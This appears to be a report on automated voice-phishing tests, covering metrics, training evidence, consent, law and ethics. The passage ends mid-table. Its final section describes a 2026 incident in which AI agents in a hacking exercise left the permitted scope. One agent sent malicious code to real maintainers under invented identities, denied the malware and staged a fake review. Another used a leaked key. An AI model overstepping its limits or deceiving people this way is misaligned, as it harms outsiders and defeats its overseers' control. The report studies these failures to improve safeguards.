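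None of these changes requires software to be more persuasive than a person, but they do have a drawback. The testing company TrustedSec notes in *Towards Continuous Social Engineering* that sending more emails raises both the chance of success and the chance that someone reports the campaign. The same presumably applies to calls. TrustedSec automated its calls mainly to save labour, because voice phishing takes a lot of time, especially when the employees are in another country. One of its consultants presented the calling tool at two hacker conferences in August 2026, according to *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (Williams, Spitzer and colleagues, 2026).

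The tester who ran a thousand calls thinks humans are still better in some respects, though the summary doesn't list them. The earlier experiments suggest what they might be. ViKing struggled when people stalled or spelled out a password, and the humans chose better questions in the John Henry match.

But the gap may be small. Stephanie Carruthers, who was on the human side in that match, told IBM that the software did "fantastic" when she had expected it to fumble. It changed its tactics and voice from call to call and got people to visit websites. She expects AI to overtake human callers eventually.

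### Measures for a company

A disclosure rate tells a company how many employees gave something away, but not whether anyone noticed the attack. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks and recommends measuring leaked login details and reports as well as clicks. For calls, a company can add three measures to the disclosure rate, which here is a share of the people who answered:

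- reporting rate = people who told the security team about the call ÷ people who answered
- time to first report = time from the first call to the first report
- identity-check rate = people who carried out the company's identity check ÷ people who answered

The check might be to hang up and call back on a number from the company directory. In the invented example below, both companies have the same disclosure rate.

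| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 200 | 200 |
| Disclosed the information | 20 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| Carried out the identity check | 150 (75%) | 30 (15%) |
| Reported the call | 60 (30%) | 4 (2%) |
| First report | After 15 minutes | After 2 hours 45 minutes |

Suppose the software completes 40 calls an hour, the disclosures are spread evenly, and the security team does not intervene because the calls are a test. Suppose also that in a real attack the team would need another 15 minutes to warn everyone, and that nobody would disclose anything after that. Company A would then lose two secrets in the first half hour, and Company B would lose 12 in three hours.

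A high reporting rate makes an early report likely. If each person has a 30% chance of reporting the call, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the first ten people called will report it (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If each person's chance is 2%, that falls to 18%.

However, an attacker who can make many calls at once could finish all 200 in ten minutes, and both companies would lose all 20 secrets before the first report. If the secrets were passwords, Company A's early report would still let it change them sooner, but only the identity check could have prevented the losses. Company B's low disclosure rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because at least 150 of its employees kept the secret without checking who was calling. Some may have been busy or not known the answer, and a different pretext might work on them.

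The identity check matters most at the help desk, where staff can't refuse every request to reset a password. Carruthers says her team has succeeded every time a client has asked it to call the help desk, pose as an employee and get a password reset. She doesn't say how many tests the team ran. A perfect record over 10 tests would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and over 30 tests with one as low as 89%. One client used a code word that changed regularly, but the testers talked an employee into revealing it. Carruthers therefore recommends combining several checks, such as having a manager vouch for the caller and sending a one-time code to a device registered in advance.

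Help-desk staff may skip identity checks if their employer judges them by how quickly they finish a call. In 2026 Google Cloud advised companies to drop speed targets for support calls that involve these checks. A test should also include some genuine requests, because otherwise a help desk that turns everyone away would get a perfect score.

Tests need to measure reporting separately because a convincing pretext may make staff less likely to report it. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey about spear phishing emails, found that personalisation was associated with less reporting among people who said they would not click. The evidence that it was also associated with less investigation was weaker. The survey recorded stated intentions, so the effect at work may differ.

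### Whether training changes behaviour

The most detailed trial of phishing training took place at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The medical centre had randomly assigned the employees to five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page, either static or interactive, with either general advice or advice about that email. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

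Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, the click-through rate was 13.8% in the control group and 12.0% in the training groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. After adjustment for the email, the month and earlier clicks, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower with training (95% interval 5% to 14%). The choice of email made a much larger difference, with 1.8% clicking on a password reset for their email account and 30.8% on a message about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

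The effect was small partly because most people barely looked at the training. More than half of the visits to a training page lasted under ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. Another reason is that each group's average includes employees who had received no training because they had not yet clicked on anything. The effect on people who saw a training page may therefore have been larger than 1.7 points.

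People who had completed an interactive training session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had been offered one but hadn't finished it. Ho and colleagues think the training itself may partly explain this, because people who completed a static page showed no such benefit. But finishing the interactive version meant answering every question, so the people who finished may simply have been more conscientious.

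The employees also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This comparison was not randomised, and it can't rule out a small lasting benefit that everyone shared.

Other studies differ on how much training helps. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study at a large company, 801 people offered training after a click went on to click on two or more emails, compared with 647 without training. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024), a study of 4,554 employees, concluded that such training works as a reminder of the threat and that hardly anyone reads the content. *An Organizational Field Experiment on Phishing and Cybersecurity Risk Homeostasis Theory* (Hobbensiefken, Balk and colleagues, 2025) found that training on phishing helped but general security training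 had no immediate effect.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more favourable to continuous training. It followed over 1,300 employees of 20 organisations for a year and compared their results with those from a first round of emails sent before the training. Click rates at UC San Diego Health varied seventeenfold between emails, so a fall in clicks from one month to the next can easily come from a less tempting email. A control group that gets the same emails without training avoids this problem.

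A company's own records can also mislead it. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* that only people who click receive training, so the trained employees were more susceptible to begin with. Their analysis, which tries to correct for this, suggests that the content of the training matters, since explicitly asking people to report suspicious emails largely eliminated the tendency of one click to lead to another.

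There is much less evidence on calls. Bullée and colleagues had four students phone 48 university researchers and try to get them to install software from an unknown website. One or two weeks before the call, some of the researchers had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder with a printed reminder.

| Warning | Complied | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None recalled | 12 of 26 | 46% | 29% to 65% |
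| One week before | 1 of 11 | 9% | 2% to 38% |
| Two weeks before | 6 of 11 | 55% | 28% to 79% |

Bullée and colleagues conclude that the warning worked, but only for a short time. Their groups are too small to establish this. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better than the test they used, gives p-values of about 0.06 both for the drop after one week and for the difference between one week and two. The researchers also counted anyone who didn't remember the leaflet as unwarned, so the warned groups included only people who had taken notice of it.

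CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's overview of his own research, gives compliance rates of 17% with a warning and 40% without. These must come from a different or larger sample, because the rates for the 48 researchers were 32% and 46%. He again found that the warning's benefit faded, and he cautions that repeating the same message doesn't help.

No controlled trial appears to have tested workplace training against automated callers. The nearest evidence is the ViKing experiment, where 20 of 60 people disclosed a secret within minutes of the strongest warning. Carruthers says that most training programmes she has seen don't cover calls, and that the rest offer only general advice, such as never giving out a password over the phone. Employees who follow that rule may still type the password into a web page when the caller asks them to.

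Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations may get more for their money from technical protection, such as physical login keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the right website. A security key might well have stopped Shapland, because the leader could not have completed the login check for him over the phone. It would not protect the name of the remote-access software in the contractor example.

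## Consent, law and ethics when people are deceived

The people who answer the phone in these tests have usually not agreed to be deceived. Asking them first could put them on their guard, so testers get permission from someone else, such as an employer, an ethics board or a contest organiser. That permission has limits, and some are tighter when the caller is software, because telephone law treats an artificial voice differently from a human one.

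### Who agreed, and to what

| Test | Who approved it | Had the person called agreed? | Did they learn the truth afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViKing trial | University ethics board | Yes, to a study that might mislead them | Yes |
| Arizona State University calls | University ethics board | No | During the call, if they had entered a digit |
| Commissioned company test | Employer | No, though staff may know that tests happen | Depends on the contract |
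| DEF CON contest | Organisers | No | Not from the organisers |
| Hackfest contest, 2025 | Organisers | No | The rules don't require it |
| Student contest, 2020 | Organisers | Yes, because judges played the employees | They knew from the start |

The ViKing participants came closest to giving real consent. They had signed up for deception studies, accepted terms explaining how Figueiredo and colleagues would use their data, and earned about £3 each. Selection is a drawback, because the researchers analysed 240 of the 1,099 people who responded, and people who sign up for deception studies may differ from ordinary office staff.

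An employer has a good claim to test its own defences, since the information and the telephones belong to it. But its consent is a poor substitute for the employees' consent, because they can't easily refuse and the employer may later hold a mistake against them.

Organisers of social engineering contests don't ask the target companies for consent. McKay reports that DEF CON's organisers tell the companies nothing in advance, for fear of affecting the result. The 2025 Hackfest rules don't require anyone to ask or inform the company, but they include a warning to contestants that breaking the rules may lead to criminal or civil proceedings.

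Chris Hadnagy, who ran the DEF CON social engineering contest from 2010, recalls in The Christian Science Monitor's *Chris Hadnagy on the Def Con hackers posing as your coworkers* that several large companies complained to the US Department of Justice before the first one. He says the FBI told him that it could not give approval but that he was within his rights. According to a 2010 news report, *Smooth-talking hackers test hi-tech titans' skills*, companies also called in the FBI, and the organisers assured it that they planned nothing illegal. Neither account amounts to a legal ruling, and both concern human callers.

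Contest organisers could ask one executive for permission and still keep the test secret from other employees, as commissioned tests do by informing only a few managers. This weakens the organisers' reason for secrecy. However, many companies would refuse, and those that accepted would probably be better prepared, so the results would make companies in general look better prepared than they are. The receptionist would also still have no say, even if an executive agreed.

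### How an ethics board can approve deception

Universities have boards that review research on people before it begins. In the United States, the federal regulation known as the Common Rule lets a board waive informed consent only if the research involves no more than minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. The waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and researchers should give participants the missing information afterwards where appropriate. Research that uses identifiable data must meet a further condition.

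Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. A fake scam call seems to qualify, because most people with a telephone get real ones. A problem with this argument is that as real scam calls become more common, more unpleasant tests would count as minimal risk.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code also requires psychologists who deceive participants to explain the deception no later than the end of data collection and to let participants withdraw their data. Withdrawals can distort a disclosure rate, since the people who disclosed something have the most reason to withdraw. In the ViKing study, 20 of the 60 people given the strongest warning disclosed the secret. If five of those 20 had withdrawn their data, the rate would have fallen from 33% to 27% (15 of 55). Researchers can respect the right to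 withdraw and limit this problem by publishing the number of withdrawals.

#### Calls without consent in Arizona

Tu and colleagues needed the waiver because they called 3,000 university staff who knew nothing about the study. They called each person only once, and gave the university's IT security group the list of numbers in advance so that its help desk could reassure anyone who reported a call. When the personnel department objected to the use of its name, the researchers invented a similar-sounding one. They had the telephone office add the invented department to the internal directory instead of forging a caller's name.

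The debriefing, which one of the researchers voiced, played only after a person had entered a digit, so at most 148 of the 3,000 people could have heard it. Someone who hung up after hearing the threat of a tax lawsuit did not learn from the call that the threat was false. Another 112 people rang the number back and got the scam message too.

Two of the safeguards failed. The journalism school noticed the calls within three hours but emailed a warning to its whole staff instead of contacting the help desk. On the second day, complaints to the ethics board stopped the study for about 12 hours while the board reviewed them. The board decided that the benefits outweighed the harm and let the calls continue.

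The board did not tell the researchers how many people complained. The number would be a poor measure of distress anyway, because the recording gave the researchers' contact details only at the end, and people who hung up early may not have known there was a board to complain to.

#### Volunteers and students

The ViKing study was easier to justify to the team's board in Lisbon, because the participants had accepted deception and the secrets were invented. The real personal data was mainly names and telephone numbers, which the researchers hashed, meaning they turned them into codes that are hard to reverse. They write that nobody could reconstruct the originals. For telephone numbers, this is true only if the hashing used a secret key, because otherwise a computer can quickly hash every possible number and look for a match.

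Student contests avoid deceiving people without their consent by having judges answer the phone. *Collegiate Social Engineering Capture the Flag Competition* describes discussions with the ethics board that began in March 2020, seven months before that year's contest. The students still looked up real employees, who had not consented, using a checklist that included the receptionist's name, staff email addresses and a photograph of a staff badge. To protect those employees, each student signed a promise not to contact the organisation and never to disclose what they had found.

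Later contests require more paperwork because they admit younger students and use AI. The 2026 requirements include a code of conduct, a media consent form and, for contestants under 18, a parent's consent (Claremont Graduate University, 2025). That year's contest simulated attacks on a community pharmacy, according to Ohio State University's *CARE Labs 6th Annual Social Engineering Competition*. Temple University's code for AI tools forbids students to generate content with personal information about real people without those people's explicit consent.

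Institutional review boards do not normally review a company's test or a public contest. The Common Rule covers research meant to produce general knowledge, mainly where a federal agency funds or conducts it, and a company looking for its own weak points is not doing that kind of research. Employees who have little say in a test are therefore also unlikely to have an independent reviewer protecting their interests.

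### US law on artificial voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls in the United States, ruled unanimously and with immediate effect that AI-generated voices are artificial in this sense. Weeks earlier, thousands of New Hampshire voters had received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and suggested they not vote in the primary, as Swenson (2026) recalls in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*.

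Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, whether a test call needs consent depends on the type of line called. The parts of the Act quoted in Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) require the called party's prior express consent for artificial-voice calls to homes, with some exceptions. They also place restrictions on calling mobiles and emergency lines with an artificial voice. The FCC describes the rule in the same way in a draft order from September 2026, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991*. Ordinary office lines are not among those listed, so the automated contractor could probably call an employee's desk telephone without consent under this rule, but not the employee's private mobile.

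An employer can at least argue that it may consent to test calls to company mobiles it pays for, because in 2015 the FCC interpreted "called party" to include both the subscriber and the usual user of a number on a business plan. The simplest approach is to ask employees to agree in writing to occasional test calls. Written consent is required only for telemarketing, but it is easier to prove.

*FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (Inside Global Tech, 2024) quotes a passage that applies the TCPA restrictions even when a live agent is on the call and speaks through the artificial voice. In the United States, a tester who talks through a cloned voice, as Rob Shapland did in his test of a senior leader, would fall under the same rule as a bot.

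The Act lets people sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. A testing firm that called 200 private mobiles without consent could therefore owe between $100,000 and $300,000, although the calls would cost only $77 at ViKing's prices. The firm could dispute the FCC's interpretation, because the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that district courts need not follow the agency's reading of the Act in such lawsuits.

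A less well-known FCC rule is a bigger obstacle to testing. It requires all artificial or prerecorded messages to begin by clearly identifying the business or person responsible for the call. The rule is not limited to homes and mobiles, and it has no exception for security tests. Read literally, it forbids a bot from opening a call with a pretext, even on an office line and with the employer's permission. A regulator may have little interest in enforcing it against a test that the employer ordered, but the contract should still account for it. The human contestants at DEF CON who pretended to be machines did not break the rule, because their voices were real.

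#### Changes under discussion

The draft that the FCC circulated for its meeting on 30 September 2026, and described as subject to change, would let callers treat a request to stop as covering only one category of informational call. It would also let them specify a single way to make the request. An employee who had agreed to test calls and then told the bot to stop calling might therefore not have legally withdrawn consent, though testers should stop calling anyway.

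A second proposal would not help testers because it covers only noncommercial political calls. The Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC for permission to use artificial voices to make such calls to mobiles without consent. The FCC invited comments on the request in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). In October, a spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order on it, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

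In 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers to say when a voice is AI-generated. CallSphere's *FCC Robocall and AI-Call Disclosure Rules*, a guide from a company that sells voice agents, describes the matter as unsettled in 2026.

### False numbers, recordings and copied voices

In the United States, the Truth in Caller ID Act prohibits displaying a false number only when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A tester who displays the client's own switchboard number with the client's permission has a good defence. A contestant in a social engineering competition has a weaker one, because the target company has not agreed to the call and the answers have some value. Hackfest requires contestants to list in advance any number they want to imitate. It also lets them call US numbers, and the Act covers callers abroad when the recipient is in the United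 States.

The New Hampshire case shows that wanting to educate the public may not protect a caller from penalties. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. A jury acquitted him of the state's criminal charges in 2025, but the FCC had already fined him $6 million because the call displayed the number of a local political figure who had nothing to do with it.

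#### Recording

US federal law allows a call to be recorded if one participant agrees, unless the purpose is criminal or wrongful. Nevada, California and several other states generally require everyone on the call to agree, and Germany makes secretly recording private speech a crime. In these places, an employer can't agree on an employee's behalf, though it can ask staff to accept recording when they are hired.

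Automated callers make a ban on recording harder to follow. The DEF CON organisers forbid recording, but a chained caller must turn the employee's words into text to hold a conversation, and send them to a language model that usually runs on another company's computers. Deleting the text afterwards limits the harm, but the words have still been captured. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people alleged that Google's AI software had listened in on their customer-service calls without their consent, and a federal court in California let the lawsuit go ahead. The judge had not yet decided whether this had happened, but the case shows that a software supplier may count as an uninvited listener.

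Letting an audience listen to the calls raises a similar difficulty. Wintermeyer describes about 300 people hearing them over loudspeakers. Wiretapping laws often cover listening in as well as recording, so a ban on recording may not settle whether an audience can lawfully listen.

#### Copied voices and borrowed names

The FCC's ruling covers cloned voices but protects only the person who receives the call. Protection for the person whose voice is copied varies by state. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, deals mainly with commercial use and with making a voice available to the public, so it might not cover a single private test call. Whatever the local law, an employer can't sensibly consent for someone whose voice is copied, because that person may have to explain for months afterwards that a strange request came from a machine.

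Impersonation can harm the person being impersonated even without voice cloning. Hadnagy recalls a contestant who found an IT director's name on a company's website and called the staff pretending to be him. One of them knew the director and texted him a warning. The director was at DEF CON, three doors away, and the story ended with a photograph of the two men together. If he had been at home that weekend, he might have spent it investigating an attack.

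Using a real company's name can also be unlawful. Since April 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited falsely posing as a business in commerce. The rule targets fraud, and it is uncertain whether it applies to a test, but testers can avoid the problem by inventing an IT contractor instead of naming a real one.

### The European duty to disclose

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that they learn, during the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act applies this requirement from 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses a cloned voice that would pass for the real person must also disclose that the sound is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

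Article 50 of the EU AI Act exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes, but a private security test is not police work. The Act also excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research, which might cover a university experiment like ViKing's, but a testing firm that sells automated calls would find it hard to rely on that exclusion.

An employer might try to satisfy the duty by telling staff in advance that some calls this autumn will come from software. That would help employees, but it probably falls short of the requirement, because they still wouldn't know whether a particular call was automated.

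### What an employer's permission settles

| Matter | Does the employer's permission settle it? |
|---|---|
| Entering the company's own computer systems | Yes, within the agreed scope |
| Entering a supplier's systems | No, the supplier must agree |
| Artificial voice to an office line | Consent is probably unnecessary, but the identification rule remains |
| Artificial voice to a private mobile | No, the person called must agree |
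| Displaying the company's own number | Largely, because it removes the wrongful intent |
| Recording where everyone must agree | No, the employee must agree too |
| Copying a colleague's voice | No, the colleague must agree |
| Telling people in the EU that the caller is AI | No |

The employer's permission matters most after a successful call. Logging in with a password obtained by deception is normally a computer crime unless the system's owner has authorised it. Permission matters less for the call itself, since most of the rules on calls protect the people on the line. In a contest, the employer has given no permission, so even the first row of the table is a "no". This is one reason why contests ask for harmless facts and use a harmless web page.

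### Whether the deception is worth it

Testers defend deception mainly by arguing that nothing else produces realistic evidence. Tu and colleagues argue that informing people would have significantly biased their results, and the effect of the warnings in the ViKing trial suggests they were right. But warning someone minutes before a call is very different from asking in January whether they would accept a test sometime that year. Very few studies have compared people who gave such general consent with people who gave none, so researchers can't say how much realism they would lose by asking.

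The evidence is also supposed to protect future victims. Hadnagy offered each company its results for free, with an hour's advice by phone. Only one company accepted after his first contest, but all except one did in the two years before the interview. The present organisers publish only general reports and don't contact the companies. This protects the employee who answered the call but leaves the company unaware of a specific weakness that an audience of hackers has just heard about. A compromise would be to send the company a summary without names, branches or times, although a firm with three receptionists could still work out who had talked.

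#### Distress and blame

A test can frighten people. The Daily Dot describes a contestant who posed as a vice president and twice threatened to fire employees who would not give him all the information he wanted. Hadnagy quickly disqualified him, but only after the employees had heard the threats. Organisers reply that they forbid the use of fear for this reason, and that such cases are rare.

Researchers' use of fear is harder to justify because there is little sign that they need it. In the Arizona study, 23 of 600 people were possibly tricked by a threat (3.8%) and 19 of 600 by a promised reward (3.2%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.4 percentage points in favour of the reward to 2.7 in favour of the threat. Threats may therefore work somewhat better, but these results are inconsistent with the idea that a test without them would miss most of the danger.

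Embarrassment is harder to prevent. Hadnagy's rule was that nobody should be embarrassed, and he describes the contest as a test of companies rather than individuals. But Wintermeyer reports tears of laughter in the audience. The employees never learn that 300 people laughed at them, which spares them pain but leaves them unable to object. Their employer may also identify them. The airline employee who raised the alarm in 2025 was in a good position because he had noticed his own mistake. A colleague who had noticed nothing might have looked much worse in the same recording.

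Companies can reduce blame by reporting results by department rather than by individual and by promising in advance that nobody will be disciplined for failing. Employees who fear punishment have a reason to hide their mistakes. Some managers object that nobody will take the test seriously without consequences, but quick reports of real attacks matter more than good test scores.

#### Publishing the methods

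Every public test may teach criminals something. Organisers and researchers answer that criminals already know the pretexts, and Tu and colleagues did base theirs on more than 150 samples of real scams. This is a good defence for publishing a familiar story about tax or computer support, but a weaker one for publishing technical details that save a beginner weeks of work, such as exact instructions for a language model or a way to get around its refusals.

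Writers differ widely in how much detail they publish. McKay agreed not to report any details of the DEF CON calls, whereas Wintermeyer's article retells several successful pretexts and ends by suggesting software for readers who want to build such bots. Figueiredo and colleagues printed much of the text that controlled their caller, arguing that such tools may already be within criminals' reach and are valuable for training. Other researchers do need the exact text to repeat the experiment, but it doesn't have to be public. Authors can publish the design, sample and results, which are nearly all a reader needs to judge a disclosure rate, and send the instructions to researchers who identify themselves and explain what they want to test.

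#### Demonstrations that sell something

Many of the people who run or win these contests sell protection against the attacks. Sponsors such as Microsoft help pay for the DEF CON event. DirectDefense advertises its victory by describing live calls to "real human targets". Those people were at work and earned nothing from the firm's publicity, whereas the ViKing participants received £3.

The security industry's involvement is justified because people with the skill to run a realistic test mostly work there, and somebody has to pay for the test. This doesn't justify using strangers' mistakes as advertising. A firm could easily demonstrate its bot on paid volunteers and publish every call, including the failures. The argument that the people called must be unsuspecting employees is much less convincing for a sales demonstration than for research.

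### What an automated caller changes

Scale is the clearest difference. If one call in a thousand causes serious distress, a contest with 160 calls has about a 15% chance of causing at least one such case (1 − 0.999¹⁶⁰), while a program that makes 10,000 calls would cause ten on average. The risk to each person is the same, so a board that looks only at individual risk might approve both. The board should also ask how many people the software will call, and require a pause after the first fifty or so to see how they reacted.

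Large numbers of calls can affect people who are not in the test. In the Arizona study, researchers used simple recordings and made 10 to 30 calls at once. In less than four and a half hours, the university's telephone office began blocking the calls because they were using up its outside lines. The researchers then made only ten calls at a time. In a hospital, filling the lines with test calls could do more harm than any of the conversations.

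Software also has no conscience. A human caller who hears that someone is close to tears can stop, apologise and explain. A chained caller receives only the words, so it may miss the distress. ViKing was told to give up on people who seemed unwilling to help, but its instructions did not cover people who seemed upset. But conscience did not restrain the contestant who threatened to fire people, and software is not competing for a prize. A program with a firm rule against threats may behave better than an ambitious human, provided someone has tested that it follows the rule. The people who chose the pretext and started the calls remain responsible, since nobody can hold a program to account.

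Whether a duty to disclose defeats the purpose of an automated test depends on what the caller has to disclose. The European duty covers only whether the caller is AI, so a bot could truthfully say that it is an automated assistant and then lie about who sent it. The DEF CON experiment, in which human callers claimed to be machines, suggests that many employees would still answer the bot's questions. The American identification rule goes further by requiring the caller to name the company responsible for the call, which removes the pretext.

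Criminals won't disclose that their callers are automated, so a company that tests only with bots that identify themselves may underestimate how many employees would fall for a real attack. It could also use human testers, who can use the same pretext without an artificial voice, or ask a group of employees to agree in advance that some callers over a year may be undisclosed bots. In the EU, even that agreement might not release the provider from its duty to disclose, because Article 50 of the AI Act contains no exception for people who have agreed not to be told.

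## Keeping an agent inside the permitted scope

Permission for a test protects people only if the caller keeps to it. Human testers can read the contract and ask when they are unsure, while an AI agent works from its instructions with whatever access its operators have given it. In July 2026 a British government laboratory discovered that agents in one of its tests had gone outside the test, and one had tried to deceive strangers.

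### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In late July it gave seven models a hacking exercise on two simulated networks. Each agent had to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data, a task that did not require contacting anyone. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations on the internet.

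| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

The 95% interval for Mythos 5 is 11% to 35%, but this assumes the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent publicly posted offers to collaborate with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

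In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched the internet for words connected with its task and found an open-source project that had nothing to do with the exercise. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and proposed a change that contained malicious code.

The agent then put pressure on the maintainers. Willison (2026), a programmer describing a diagram from the institute's technical report, lists five file transfers and emails to both maintainers under invented names. When another user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. A second invented account then said it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the model's reasoning, the agent planned to post this a few minutes after the denial so that it would look independent. Without being instructed to deceive anyone, the agent had invented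 a second pretext, in the terms used for the contractor's call, to support the first.

The maintainer refused the code, but a suspicious member of the public had run it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no resulting harm, though it writes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access key that another developer's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside services, and made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. The server setup did not work. The report mentions no messages to people.

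AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. The timeline of the most serious run alone covers 34.5 hours.

### What made it possible

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Willison is not surprised that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. Even so, 112 of the 122 runs produced no unsanctioned action.

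Mistakes in the task added to the problem. In some runs, AISI had given the agent wrong instructions that implied no solution existed inside the permitted networks, which gave it more reason to look elsewhere. But this explains only part of the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went outside those networks.

The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet and did not rule out social engineering. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that the technical report lists the missing prohibitions among five possible contributing factors. AISI had not thought such prohibitions clearly necessary for models trained to behave well. Nobody had built real-time monitoring for the exercise, either.

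In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier concluded from the published instructions that the models had broken no rules but had found loopholes, as a genie would. A commenter on the post quotes an instruction that told the agents not to give up if their first approach failed.

This reading fits the missing rules about the internet, but it fits the list of targets less well, since few people would take permission to attack three named networks as permission to attack everyone else. Still, a company could easily leave a similar gap. Suppose it asks an agent to find out which remote-access software it uses and lists the office numbers the agent may call, but forgets to mention private contacts. An agent that gets no answer at the office might look up an employee's husband.

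Outside experts disagree about whether to blame the people or the models. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, points out that developers have enormous financial reasons to prevent such behaviour and still can't. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames faulty test environments for the recent failures at AI laboratories and argues that years-old security standards would have prevented them. Whoever is right, a tester can't retrain the model, so the environment is the part to fix first.

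### Whether the agent treated its targets as real

In August, AISI could not say whether the agent had recognised that it was acting against real people. Mythos 5 had called them "personas" in its reasoning, as if they were characters in the exercise. Anthropic had at first taken similar statements at face value in other incidents where its models attacked real systems during tests. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

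Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the question experimentally at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task regularly replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent proposed the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. A program without internet access simulated everything the agent did next.

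They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope. With about four clarifications, it answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs (12%, 95% interval 4% to 30%).

The prohibition therefore helped a great deal, which supports Schneier's emphasis on the rules, but it did not work every time. It might be more effective in the original instructions, where testers normally put such limits, than in a summary of earlier work.

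Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reasoned towards whatever conclusion allowed it to continue the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often argued that a file of instructions for AI coding assistants showed the project was a planted target, although many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes argued that this route must be intended because the others were blocked, which assumes the conclusion. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

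Eight models were tested in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was peculiar to one incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. These figures understate how common deception was. Opus 4.8, for instance, created a fake identity in 54 of its 200 runs, and many of its runs ended early because they reached the limit on text length.

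The low rates are hard to interpret because Anthropic's newer models often recognised that their behaviour was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is uncertain for a different reason: in 89% of runs, it correctly wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated. A tester can reasonably prefer a model with a low rate, but that model may not behave the same way with real people.

Anthropic analysed the incident itself in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company judged the behaviour severe. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review, which METR does not appear to have published by early December 2026.

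### Safeguards when the test involves people

AISI could have prevented the incident by cutting off internet access. A company that uses an agent to test its staff has to allow some outside contact, so it must control that contact instead. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. The software therefore has to enforce the limits set in the contract.

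| Safeguard | Failure in July 2026 that it addresses | What could still go wrong in a test by telephone |
|---|---|---|
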